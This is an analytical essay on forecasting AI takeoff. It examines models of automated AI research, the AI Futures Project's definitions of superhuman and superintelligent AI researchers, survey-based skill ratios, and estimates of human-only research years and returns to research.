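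Trammell doesn't estimate which case is most likely and says that hardly anyone has studied the question, so the report gives no reason to move a forecast by any particular number of years. But it weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. In Trammell's model, this faster improvement is necessary for an explosion on fixed hardware but no longer sufficient.

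Automation could also raise the ceiling suddenly. New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Genewein and colleagues add that identical AIs could share what they learn by averaging their weight updates. This would make coordination easier but would not shorten training runs, so the serial steps in experiments may be the harder limit to remove. Trammell treats improvements in each copy's intelligence as a separate source of progress, so the ceiling matters less for a forecast like the AI Futures Project's, in which better research taste drives most of the takeoff.

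Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The effect of adding researchers is hard to judge from history because science has become harder as it has grown. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. PhilGoetz concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), said that each publishable experiment had to be much more complicated than the last. Both explanations fit the decline, but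 only PhilGoetz's implies that a larger workforce would be of little use.

### Whether numbers can replace quality

Some AI research may be beyond a group of researchers, even if they coordinate perfectly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes standard models for treating a good researcher as equal to some number of worse ones. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

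Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Greater efficiency gives a company more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do a larger share of the tasks. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of copies can multiply research capacity by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the most that unlimited copies could achieve is about a 6-fold increase if AI can do half the tasks, a 370-fold increase if it can do 90 percent, and a 130,000-fold increase if it can do 99 percent. The remaining human work matters less and less, but at any given level of capability it still sets a limit.

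Greater capability can't make up for a lack of numbers either. An AI that learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same compute over all of them. Tadepalli finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Based on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the supply of automated labor 1.07 times (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the ceiling set by the remaining human work 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). Progress keeps accelerating only if both figures are above 1, which happened in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

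Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that a shortage of automated researchers is more likely to hold back progress than a shortage of tasks they can do. However, Tadepalli measures capability as the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. This doesn't capture whether AI performs a task better than the best human, which is what separates a SIAR from a SAR. The model also leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

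### Whether speed and numbers would be enough for superintelligence

Bostrom's definitions allow an AI to be superintelligent through speed or numbers alone, whereas the AI Futures Project requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to do better work than the best humans. Genewein and colleagues think an AI that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it below ASI.

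Yet speed and numbers might be enough to pass their own test for ASI, which is to outdo in one year what tens of thousands of experts would do in ten. Suppose a company had Kokotajlo and Lifland's 50,000 agents, and they equaled the best experts in every field. They could do the experts' ten years of work in four months if the problem required only thinking and the agents were as diverse and well coordinated as the humans.

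If one of the ten years were spent waiting for experiments that the AI couldn't shorten, the agents would need that year plus nine thirtieths of another, or about 1.3 years, and they would fail. They would pass only if waiting made up no more than about eight months of the ten years. They might well pass in mathematics, but a single drug trial could take longer than eight months. Newer technology would give them some advantage, since the imaginary experts have only what existed in 2010. But the test covers virtually all tasks, so a workforce with no advantage in quality would probably fail it.

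There may also be problems that no number of experts would solve in a reasonable time. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a view among physicists that without Einstein, someone else would eventually have discovered special relativity, but general relativity might have come much later. Physics already had many capable people, and on this view a few more would not have helped much. According to the essay, a million Einsteins would also probably not make a million times the progress on one project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

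The distinction between speed and quality becomes less clear at high enough speeds. In principle, a person who could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand fast enough could beat any human player. But someone would first have to invent the program. A workforce that is only fast and numerous would have to make that kind of discovery with human-level ability before its speed could make up for what it lacked in quality.

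## Measuring superintelligence by the gap between top and median researchers

The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) using the gap in quality between a company's median researcher and its top researcher. This gap serves as a unit for measuring AIs that are better than the best human researcher. An AI as good as the top researcher is one gap above the median, and a SIAR is three gaps above the median.

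### The gap as a multiple

In the April 2025 version, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap on a logarithmic scale of the value of a researcher's labor, so going up by twice the gap means multiplying that value by the same ratio twice. If the top researcher's labor is worth k times the median researcher's, a SIAR's must be worth k² times the top researcher's, or k³ times the median's.

The logarithm makes the test much harder. Suppose the median researcher produces 1 unit of progress and the top researcher produces 3.25, the ratio that Kokotajlo and Lifland use for research taste. On an ordinary scale, the gap is 2.25 units, and an AI two gaps above the top researcher would produce 7.75 units, or 2.4 times as much as that researcher. On the logarithmic scale, the AI must produce about 34 units, or 10.6 times as much as the top researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 10.

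They chose the logarithm because it fits the distribution of AI researchers' abilities better. One reason it might fit is that differences in skill multiply during a project. Second Thoughts gives the example of a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each step, so the whole project takes four times as long.

The 2025 definition is worded slightly inconsistently. It requires an AI whose lead over the top researcher is two doublings larger than that researcher's lead over the median, and equates this with twice the distance. With a top-to-median ratio of 3.25, two extra doublings would require an AI 13 times as good as the top researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own calculation uses twice the distance, which means squaring the ratio, and gives 10.6. The two readings agree only when the ratio is exactly 4.

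### The gap in standard deviations

The December 2025 version works from ranks. The AI Futures Project finds an AI's position in four steps:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile among them.
3. Convert that percentile into s, the number of standard deviations (SDs) above the median at which it falls on a bell curve.
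4. Call the AI a SIAR when s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median)).

The imaginary researchers are necessary because a ranking among real researchers can't separate AIs that are better than all of them. An AI slightly better than all 1,000 researchers at a company would rank first, and so would an AI a hundred times better. With unlimited draws, a few imaginary researchers would be better than either AI, so the two AIs would have different ranks.

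The median is at 0 SDs by definition, so the rule simplifies to s(SIAR) = 3 × s(top). In the model, the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, making them the best of a thousand and 3.1 SDs above the median. A SIAR is therefore 9.3 SDs above the median, a level that only about one person in 140 quintillion would reach on a bell curve.

The model assumes that each SD multiplies research taste by about the same factor. Lifland originally estimated that the top researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, or a factor of about 1.5 per SD. A SIAR is three times as many SDs above the median as the top researcher, so its taste is 3.7³ (about 51) times the median researcher's and about 14 times the top researcher's.

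The 2025 and later rules agree as long as each SD keeps multiplying taste by the same factor. If each SD raises taste by a smaller and smaller factor above the human range, an AI could reach 9.3 SDs with much less than 14 times the top researcher's taste. It would then be a SIAR under the later rule but not under the 2025 rule.

The factor of two in both rules is a convention. If the AI had to be only one gap above the top researcher, it would need 6.2 SDs and 3.7 times that researcher's taste. Three gaps would require 12.4 SDs and 51 times that researcher's taste.

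### Evidence for the ratio

Kokotajlo and Lifland got their ratios by surveying eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Their guess beforehand was 4 times. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which research taste alone accounted for 3.25.

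They used the lower figure to define how much better a SIAR is than the top researcher, because they expect taste to limit progress once AI can do all the engineering. If they had used 6.25, a SIAR would have to be 39 times as good as the top researcher.

Eight friends are a very small sample, and none of them has seen a company staffed entirely by copies of its best researcher. The question also differs slightly from the definition, because it was about the speed of research at a company where everyone shares the same chips, while the definition concerns the value of labor and leaves out compute shortages. A shortage of chips would hold back the better staff too, so the answers might understate the gap in skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess is that measuring labor directly would give roughly the same result. They also cite conversations with researchers and large salary differences,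 but neither gives a precise ratio.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste. Brendan Halstead, another contributor, used 4.35, partly because of the same results. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of about 4.

In P-Zero's preliminary results, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks that have checkable answers. These results are better evidence of how fast AI's taste is improving than of how much human researchers differ from each other, so they only modestly support a higher ratio.

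Any error in the ratio grows when the rule squares it:

| Top researcher's skill relative to the median | Where the ratio comes from | SIAR relative to the median | SIAR relative to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 times | 2025 survey, research taste only | 34 times | 11 times |
| 3.7 times | Lifland, 2025 | 51 times | 14 times |
| 4 times | Lifland, 2026 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 4.35 times | Halstead, 2026 | 82 times | 19 times |
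| 6.25 times | 2025 survey, all research skills | 244 times | 39 times |

### One company or a whole field

The gap also depends on which researchers count. The 2025 version compares a SIAR with researchers at one company, but artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a whole profession. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

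If so, a top researcher who is 3.25 times as good as the company's median is roughly 10 to 33 times as good as the world's median. With the gap measured from the world's median, an AI two gaps above the top researcher would have to be between 95 and 1,060 times as good as that researcher, instead of about 10 times. The requirement rises only because the median comes from a different group of people.

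The threshold can move within a single company too. Suppose the top researcher is four times as good as the median, and the company dismisses the weaker half of its staff. The new median is the old 75th percentile, which is about 1.35 times as good as the old median if skill is lognormal. The top researcher is now about three times as good as the median, so the SIAR threshold falls from 16 times the top researcher to about 9 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland dealt with a similar problem in their requirement for 30 times as many agents as researchers by fixing the number of researchers at a 2025 projection. The skill gap needs to be held at a fixed value too.

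Group size matters under the later rule because the best member of a larger group is usually further above the median. The best of 100 people is about 2.3 SDs above it, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.7. Tripling those figures puts the SIAR at 7 SDs for the smaller group and 11 for the larger. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, the SIAR has 7 times the top researcher's taste in the smaller group and 23 times in the larger.

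These problems are worse for ASI because the rule then covers virtually every cognitive task. Few people become theoretical physicists, and universities select them strictly, so the median physicist may be fairly close to the best. The gap may be much wider in an occupation that almost anyone can enter. An AI would then need a much larger lead in that occupation than in physics, only because of who does each job.

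The AI Futures Project therefore changed what "the median professional" means in its December 2025 definition of ASI. It now means the median of everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test, if they had all received professional training in the task. This makes the population the same for every task, but nobody can observe such a group. Most people who take the SAT never train as physicists, for example, so it is hard to say how good the median test taker would be at physics after years of training.

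The rule uses ranks, so it still works if the median test taker would be very bad at physics. But a large reference group puts the threshold very high. If the best human were the best of 10 million people, they would be about 5.2 SDs above the median, and an ASI would be 15.6 SDs above it.

The SIAR definition still uses the company's own researchers, so "two gaps above the best human" means different things for the two milestones.

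### What 9 standard deviations would mean

Nobody has ever been 9 standard deviations (SDs) above the median at anything, if SDs are calculated by mapping people's ranks onto a normal distribution. On that measure, the best of the 8 billion people alive is only about 6.3 SDs above it.

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies the same conversion to competition mathematics, where the number of people at each level is known. It estimates that about one American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 5.1 SDs. AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in July 2026, so they are at least at that level in this kind of mathematics. They could be far above it, but the contest can't measure ability beyond a perfect score.

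The model's assumptions about 9.3 SDs are therefore extrapolated from people between 0 and about 3 SDs above the median. Thomas Kwa, who wrote a summary of the model after discussing it with Lifland, questioned this step. If 3 SDs multiply taste by 3.7, 9 SDs should multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. Kwa had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times better.

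Lifland replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so taste grows more slowly than this calculation implies as it approaches the limit. He thinks steady multiplication is a good approximation near the human range, and cited a survey with twelve responses as evidence. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher should equal the gain per SD between the median and the top, giving a ratio of 1. Lifland found a median ratio of 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

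This gives some support for the shape of the curve among humans, though Lifland warned against relying much on such a small survey. It leaves Kwa's question open, because two thirds of the distance from the median researcher to a SIAR is above the top human. Because of the upper limit, 51 times the median and 14 times the top are also slight overestimates at best, and large ones if the limit is close. Greenblatt makes a comparable extrapolation in the Redwood Research essay, assuming that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals by the same factor.

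Kwa also doubted that the model treats the best human researchers correctly. The model averages the taste of everyone on the staff, but the best few people at a company often set the direction for the rest, so they may contribute much more than an average reflects. Lifland said his group had meant to change this but ran out of time. The survey question also compares two imaginary companies, each staffed by equals, so it can't be used to measure how much one outstanding person is worth at a real company, where hundreds of others carry out that person's ideas.

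### Whether there is room above the best human

A SIAR is possible only if research taste can far exceed the best person's. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments, which leaves plenty of room for a SIAR that is 10 or 16 times better.

Their main argument is that human research ability has a long upper tail with no sign of leveling off. The average person could hardly do AI research at all, the median researcher at a leading company is very good at it, and the top researcher is several times better than the median. The best researcher alive is therefore unlikely to be the best possible.

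To guess how far human research ability could extend beyond today's best, they use Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the unseen part of something is probably about as large as the part already seen. By this reasoning, the best possible human researcher could be about as far above today's best as today's best are above their more ordinary peers. They suggest that a thousand Earths, or a million, would contain someone with perhaps 10 times the research taste of today's best researcher, roughly the level of a SIAR. They call this highly speculative.

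The later model's bell curve implies smaller gains. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, a population a thousand times as large would produce someone about twice as good as that person, and one a million times as large would produce someone about 3.4 times as good. Finding someone 10 times as good would require either a population vastly larger than Earth's or a distribution with a heavier tail than the model assumes.

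However, AI doesn't have to come from the human distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that designers can change an AI's size, architecture and way of learning, which allows far more variation than exists among human brains. They admit it is hard to know how much this would help, and compare themselves to a caveman on a beach wondering how deep the ocean is miles from shore.

Einstein is a popular example of how much a small advantage at the top can matter. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that he was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but achieved far more. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain presumably had no more raw computing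 power than his colleagues' brains. The essay concludes that an AI slightly above Einstein's level might likewise achieve far more than one slightly below it.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections:

- Einstein's lead may have been relative. In science the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, so someone slightly ahead of everyone else can collect most of the discoveries without being much more capable.
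- Physics may have become harder. Many very intelligent people have worked on it since, and few have had a year like 1905, which could mean that an equal mind would now achieve less.
- Evolution didn't select people for abstract physics, so a lucky variation in one brain could bring a large improvement. Developers already train AI for abstract reasoning, and may have no such easy improvement left to find.

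The first objection weakens the case based on famous scientists more than it weakens the survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster a whole company would make progress, and a company doesn't go faster just because a different employee gets the credit. The second objection can also apply to AI research, since its easy discoveries will run out too. Another commenter replied that Einstein's advantage was less in raw brainpower than in creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. If those traits are rare for cultural reasons, people may still be missing discoveries within human reach.

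The third objection is part of a wider dispute about whether differences among people can tell us anything about minds more capable than any person's. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses one reason to think they can't, which is that people may differ largely because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations. The best researchers would then be people with few such mutations, and their lead over everyone else would show how much the mutations impair ability, but very little about how hard it is to improve the human design. Slate Star Codex doubts that this is the whole story, because it doesn't explain why the difference between a mouse and an average person seems so much greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

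AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, and disputes the idea that the range is tiny. Since the SIAR rule uses that range as its unit, a wide range makes the milestone more demanding. AI Impacts doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above the range.

An AI might not need an extraordinary advantage in any one skill to be a SIAR. If research skills multiply, as they do in the programming example, then an AI 2.4 times as good as the top researcher at choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results would be about 14 times as good overall. That seems more plausible than a 14-fold lead in one skill, but it still requires room for improvement in all three. If the best possible taste were only five times that of the best human, no AI could meet the 2025 definition of a SIAR,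 even if it were a far better researcher than anyone alive.

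## Counting the distance between milestones in human-only research years

If an AI 10 or 16 times as good as the best human researcher is possible, a forecaster still has to estimate how much research it would take to build. In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured this in human-only research years. They estimated about 4 such years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and 19 from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The 80 percent interval for the second estimate is 2.3 to 380 years.

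### The thought experiment

Suppose a company has just built a superhuman coder, and its staff now have to build a SAR without using the coder to speed up their work. They can't hire more people, buy more chips, or use more computation to train the SAR than they used to train the coder, so they have to rely on better software. The distance from the coder to the SAR in human-only years is the time they would take.

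The staff can still experiment on the coder, because AI researchers need AI systems to study. They can also use it to produce training data, or train another model to imitate it. But they can't use it to write their code, suggest experiments or improve the training process. For help with their own work, they can use only AI from 2024 or earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base the size of the staff on a projection of what a leading company would employ if AI had automated no research. Otherwise, a company could change the distance to the next milestone just by laying off staff, as it could with the gap between top and median researchers.

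Measuring a step in human-only research years separates how hard it is from how much AI speeds it up. Two forecasters might both expect a step to take one year, one because they think it requires 5 years of human research and AI will make research 5 times as fast, the other because they think it requires 50 years and AI will make research 50 times as fast. Evidence that AI was speeding up research only fivefold would lengthen the second forecast but not change the first.

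Human-only years also help a forecaster avoid a mistake about diminishing returns. An AI that doubles the speed of research doesn't double the growth rate of software forever, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. The AI Futures Project left this effect out of its 2025 model of the period before the superhuman coder. Correcting the mistake, and lowering the estimates of how much early AI helps, made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

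As Lifland explained on AXRP, the takeoff forecast could divide human-only years by the speedup from AI because it compares humans and AI at the same stage of research, with the same problems remaining. The estimate of human-only years still has to account for those problems getting harder, which is the main challenge.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this distance by considering what the first superhuman coder might lack:

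| What the coder lacks | Probability | Human-only years (median) | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 | None given |
| Skills it could learn with no more training compute than the coder needed | 25% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Skills that would take more training compute to learn | 30% | About 5 | 2 to 15 |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 | 2 to 15 |

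In the two middle cases, the coder lacks research skills because it was never trained in them. The staff would have to build new training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring the AI's attempts. An AI might practice replicating a paper, managing a team of AI coders, or predicting the result of an experiment. It might also practice predicting the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, using only training data from before that period.

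Many of these tasks are hard to score because nobody knows for certain which research ideas were best to pursue. This could make the environments very hard to build. However, some coding tasks have the same problem. It is also hard to score whether a program is secure, clean and faithful to what the scientist wanted, and the company must have found some way around this to build a superhuman coder. The same methods might work for research with a little adjustment.

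If the new training needs no more compute than the old, the staff mostly have to design, build and test the environments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take one to four years. It would take longer if the AI had to practice on much bigger projects. For example, teams of AI agents might need to work on research projects that take years of subjective time, instead of coding projects that take months. The staff have no extra compute for this, so they would first have to find algorithms that reduced the compute needed for training.

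In the last case, new environments would not be enough. Original research may require an AI to learn efficiently from little data when coding does not, and that ability could depend on the AI's basic design. Or the AI's training method may work only on tasks with clear right answers, which are more common in coding than in research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think such a problem would take years, not decades, to solve, because researchers have overcome many similar ones. Their example is the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they say took about a decade. It actually took about five years. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play, appeared in 2021.

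Historical examples like this one don't match the thought experiment very well. AI researchers had more computing power each year, so the same progress might have taken longer on fixed hardware. But far fewer people worked on AI then than a leading company and its competitors are projected to employ in 2027, so a larger workforce might have needed less time. The case estimates don't explicitly adjust for either difference.

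For the 85 percent of cases in which there is a gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a single lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80 percent interval from 1.5 to 10. This is a reasonable summary of the three cases, which when combined directly give a median just under 4 years and an interval of roughly 1.3 to 12. Including the 15 percent chance of no gap lowers the median to about 3.4 years.

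These numbers assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most obstacles that could make a SAR infeasible in 2027 would also have made a superhuman coder infeasible, so if the coder arrives that early, few obstacles are likely to remain. Lifland similarly argued on AXRP that if AI automates coding soon, this would suggest that large gains in ability take relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and that the later milestones probably do too.

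By this reasoning, 4 years would be too low for a superhuman coder that arrives in the 2030s. Kokotajlo is less sure. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he suggested that a late takeoff might be very fast, partly because the first methods to reach the milestones would use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick software improvements.

### From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher

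A SAR is already as good as the best human researcher, so it is harder to list what it might lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead extrapolate from the time AI takes to pass through the human range. They start from the automated median researcher, an AI about as good as the median researcher at the company. On a logarithmic scale, a SIAR is twice as far above a SAR as a SAR is above the automated median researcher.

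The extrapolation assumes that each doubling of the research stock, meaning all the research done so far on AI software, multiplies an AI's research ability by the same factor. This implies diminishing returns. If the stock is 10 years of work, the first doubling takes 10 more years and the second takes another 20, for the same proportional gain.

Let M be the research stock when AI reaches the level of the median researcher, and S the stock when it reaches SAR. The human-only years from SAR to SIAR, H, then follow in four steps:

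1. Going from the median researcher to SAR multiplies the research stock by S/M.
2. SIAR is twice as far away on the logarithmic scale, so the stock must grow by that factor twice, or (S/M)².
3. The stock at SIAR is therefore S × (S/M)².
4. The staff have already done S years of that work, which leaves H = S × ((S/M)² − 1).

Kokotajlo and Lifland set M at 10 years. Their median estimate is that getting from the median researcher to SAR takes 5 more years, so S is 15. The stock then has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 to about 34 years, which takes 19 years. Their 80 percent interval for the 5-year estimate runs from 1 to 25 years:

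| Median researcher to SAR | Stock at SAR (S) | Stock at SIAR | SAR to SIAR (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years | 13 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 years | 15 years | 34 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 80 years | 60 years |
| 25 years | 35 years | 429 years | 394 years |

The top and bottom rows nearly reproduce the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The small difference at the top probably arises because the published figures come from a simulation with random draws.

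If research didn't get harder, going twice as far would take twice as long, so a 5-year gap would lead to a 10-year one. Diminishing returns raise this to 19 years. The effect is much stronger for longer gaps, so an input that varies by a factor of 25 produces an output that varies by a factor of about 170. The wide range for SIAR therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how long AI takes to get from the median researcher to the best one, which the formula magnifies.

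Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 years by adding some time for the period before the superhuman coder to their 4-year estimate from superhuman coder to SAR. They expect the first superhuman coder's research taste to be only at the company's 25th percentile, but its coding would more than make up for this. AI would therefore match the median researcher's overall value up to three months before the superhuman coder arrives.

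They count those three months as up to three human-only years, reasoning that a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast. But three months at five times the normal speed is only 15 months of human research. Using 15 months instead makes little difference to the median, because the total is then still 4 to 5 years.

A more important discrepancy is in the 90th percentile for the step from superhuman coder to SAR. They cite 20 years to support the wide interval around the 5 years, but their summary of that step gives 10. If they had added the same three years to 10, the upper end would have been about 13 years instead of 25. The formula would then give about 100 years from SAR to SIAR instead of nearly 400.

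The lower end of 1 year is easier to defend. A coder with excellent taste would be at or near SAR, but it would have passed the median researcher some time earlier. The distance from the median researcher to SAR must therefore be more than zero, even if the distance from the coder to SAR is zero.

The 10-year research stock is also a quick estimate. A smaller stock makes the remaining work longer, because the same 5 years are then a larger proportional increase. The formula gives 30 years from SAR to SIAR with a stock of 5 years, and 14 years with a stock of 20 years.

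The units may also differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the stock in years of research at the 2025 rate, then add years of work by the staff projected for 2027. If that staff got twice as much done each year, the existing stock would be worth only 5 years of its work, and the answer would again be 30.

As a check, three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates of the human-only time from SAR to SIAR, assuming that a SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined median was 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27.

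The two medians are fairly close given how uncertain everyone is, but the upper ends differ much more. For the formula to give 27 years, AI would have to go from the median researcher to SAR in about 6 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for 25. Three forecasters can't settle which is right, but their answers show that people can accept the same milestone definitions and still see little chance of a gap of centuries.

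### Returns to research

If each doubling of the research stock is assumed to bring the same proportional gain in research ability, r is the number of times that ability doubles for each doubling of the stock. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes AI four times as good at research.

The value of r determines whether AI progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research on fixed hardware. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it is now twice as good. The time each doubling takes, relative to the previous one, is therefore

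b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, then b is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, the doublings all take the same time, and if r is below 1, they get slower.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate r from their estimate for the human range. Five years of research raise the stock from 10 to 15 years, or about 0.58 doublings. They estimate that going from the median researcher to SAR makes AI's contribution to research about five times as large, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the step took 10 years instead, the stock would double once, and r would be 2.3.

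The value r = 4 therefore restates the guesses behind the 19-year estimate and isn't independent evidence for it. The AI Futures Project later described the parameter as "crudely estimated". It is still useful because other researchers have tried to estimate r from data. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and he had lowered it to 1.2 by the time of the 2025 forecast.

The difference is larger than it may look. If AI still becomes five times as good between the median researcher and SAR, and the stock still starts at 10 years, the human-only years for each value of r are as follows:

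| r | Median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 years | 19 years | 59% |
| 2.3 | 10 years | 60 years | 67% |
| 2 | 12 years | 89 years | 71% |
| 1.2 | 28 years | 521 years | 89% |

Progress accelerates in every row, so Davidson's numbers also imply an intelligence explosion. But reaching a SIAR takes more than 25 times as much work with r at 1.2 as with r at 4. The comparison is rough because Davidson mainly measures gains in efficiency, not in the quality of research.

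That difference in measurement is also the main reason for the disagreement. Davidson's method estimates how much less compute a modern algorithm needs to match an old AI system, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call measuring down. Measuring up would mean estimating how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a modern system. That number could be far larger, or even infinite if the old algorithm could never catch up, like Carlsen against the chess programs.

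Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't enough, though they note that r = 2 is within their own range of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that it is harder to measure how much compute an older algorithm would need to match a newer model. Nobody is likely to pay for the very expensive training run needed to bring a 2015 algorithm up to the level of a 2025 model.

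Tadepalli's separate estimates for efficiency and capability fit this explanation. The efficiency estimate, 1.07, is close to Davidson's later one, while the capability estimate, 3.45, is closer to 4. Tadepalli doesn't directly measure how good AI's research is, but this suggests that both sides could be roughly right about different quantities.

Writing for Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that r is lower still, probably near or below 1, given how much research relies on data and on compute for experiments. Even if r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 soon after an intelligence explosion began, so software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before progress slowed. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these limits matter but expect r to stay well above 1.

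In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave different figures for its own earlier forecast, stating that the model had used r = 2.77 and r = 1.56 "at different points". These correspond to doublings that take 64 and 78 percent as long as the ones before. Neither figure matches the original 4, but the 2025 medians nearly reproduce both if one calculates r separately for the later milestones:

- From SAR to SIAR, the research stock rises from 15 to 34 years and the AI speeds up research 10 times as much, so r is about 2.8.
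- From SIAR to artificial superintelligence, the stock rises from 34 to 129 years and the speedup grows 8-fold, so r is about 1.56.

If this is where the figures come from, r drops from 4 to 2.8 because Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different multiplier for each step, not because research gets harder. They calculated r = 4 from a fivefold difference between the median researcher and SAR. For the step to SIAR, which is twice as large, they squared the 3.25-fold difference in research taste and got about 10. Squaring 5 would have given 25 and kept r at 4. They deliberately lowered r further, to 1.56, because they expected returns to fall as AI approached superintelligence.

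The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how the 2025 forecast behaved at its upper milestones. They also bring the forecast closer to Davidson's two estimates, one of which is below 1.56 and the other above it.

### Whether a gap of centuries means anything

Lifland now considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method. On AXRP in August 2026, he said "it's just kind of hard to know how to ask" about them. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas, and Lifland roughly extrapolated those to the higher milestones.

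Estimating these distances is hard partly because nobody has experienced the situation. An AI researcher can say how long a project took, or guess how much slower it would have been with a tenth of the compute. It is much harder to imagine a company that owns a superhuman coder, refuses to use it, and works for 19 years on the same chips. A 380-year estimate would span many generations of researchers, and it would be strange to assume that nothing else about their tools or methods changed.

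The long answers are easier to understand as amounts of work than as periods of history. In the formula, 19 years means the company needs a little over twice the research stock it had at SAR, and 380 years means it needs about 12 times as much. Multiplying all past research by 12 is a lot, but it isn't absurd, particularly for a company with a vast number of AI researchers.

Even read this way, the numbers rest on a risky extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep r constant between SAR and SIAR, although they expect it to fall over time, because they think the change would be small over short periods. This is reasonable if the stock roughly doubles, but less so if it has to grow 12-fold, since the easiest improvements would have been made long before then. If software on the existing chips reached its limit before AI became a SIAR, no amount of further research would be enough, and the true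 number of research years would be infinite.

The distance could also be infinite because of human limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to eventually make discoveries that human civilization could never have made, just as chimpanzees could never have made ours. If a step requires such a discovery, humans alone would never complete it. AI would also be infinitely faster than humans at that step, and dividing an infinite distance by an infinite speedup doesn't give a defined calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they aren't sure how to deal with this.

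The problem is worse for SIAR than for SAR. Some humans already have the skills that a SAR needs, so human researchers could plausibly work out how to build one. Nobody has the skills of a SIAR, which makes the pace of human researchers a less natural unit for measuring the distance to it. Human researchers may still be able to build one, since people have often built machines that do things people can't.

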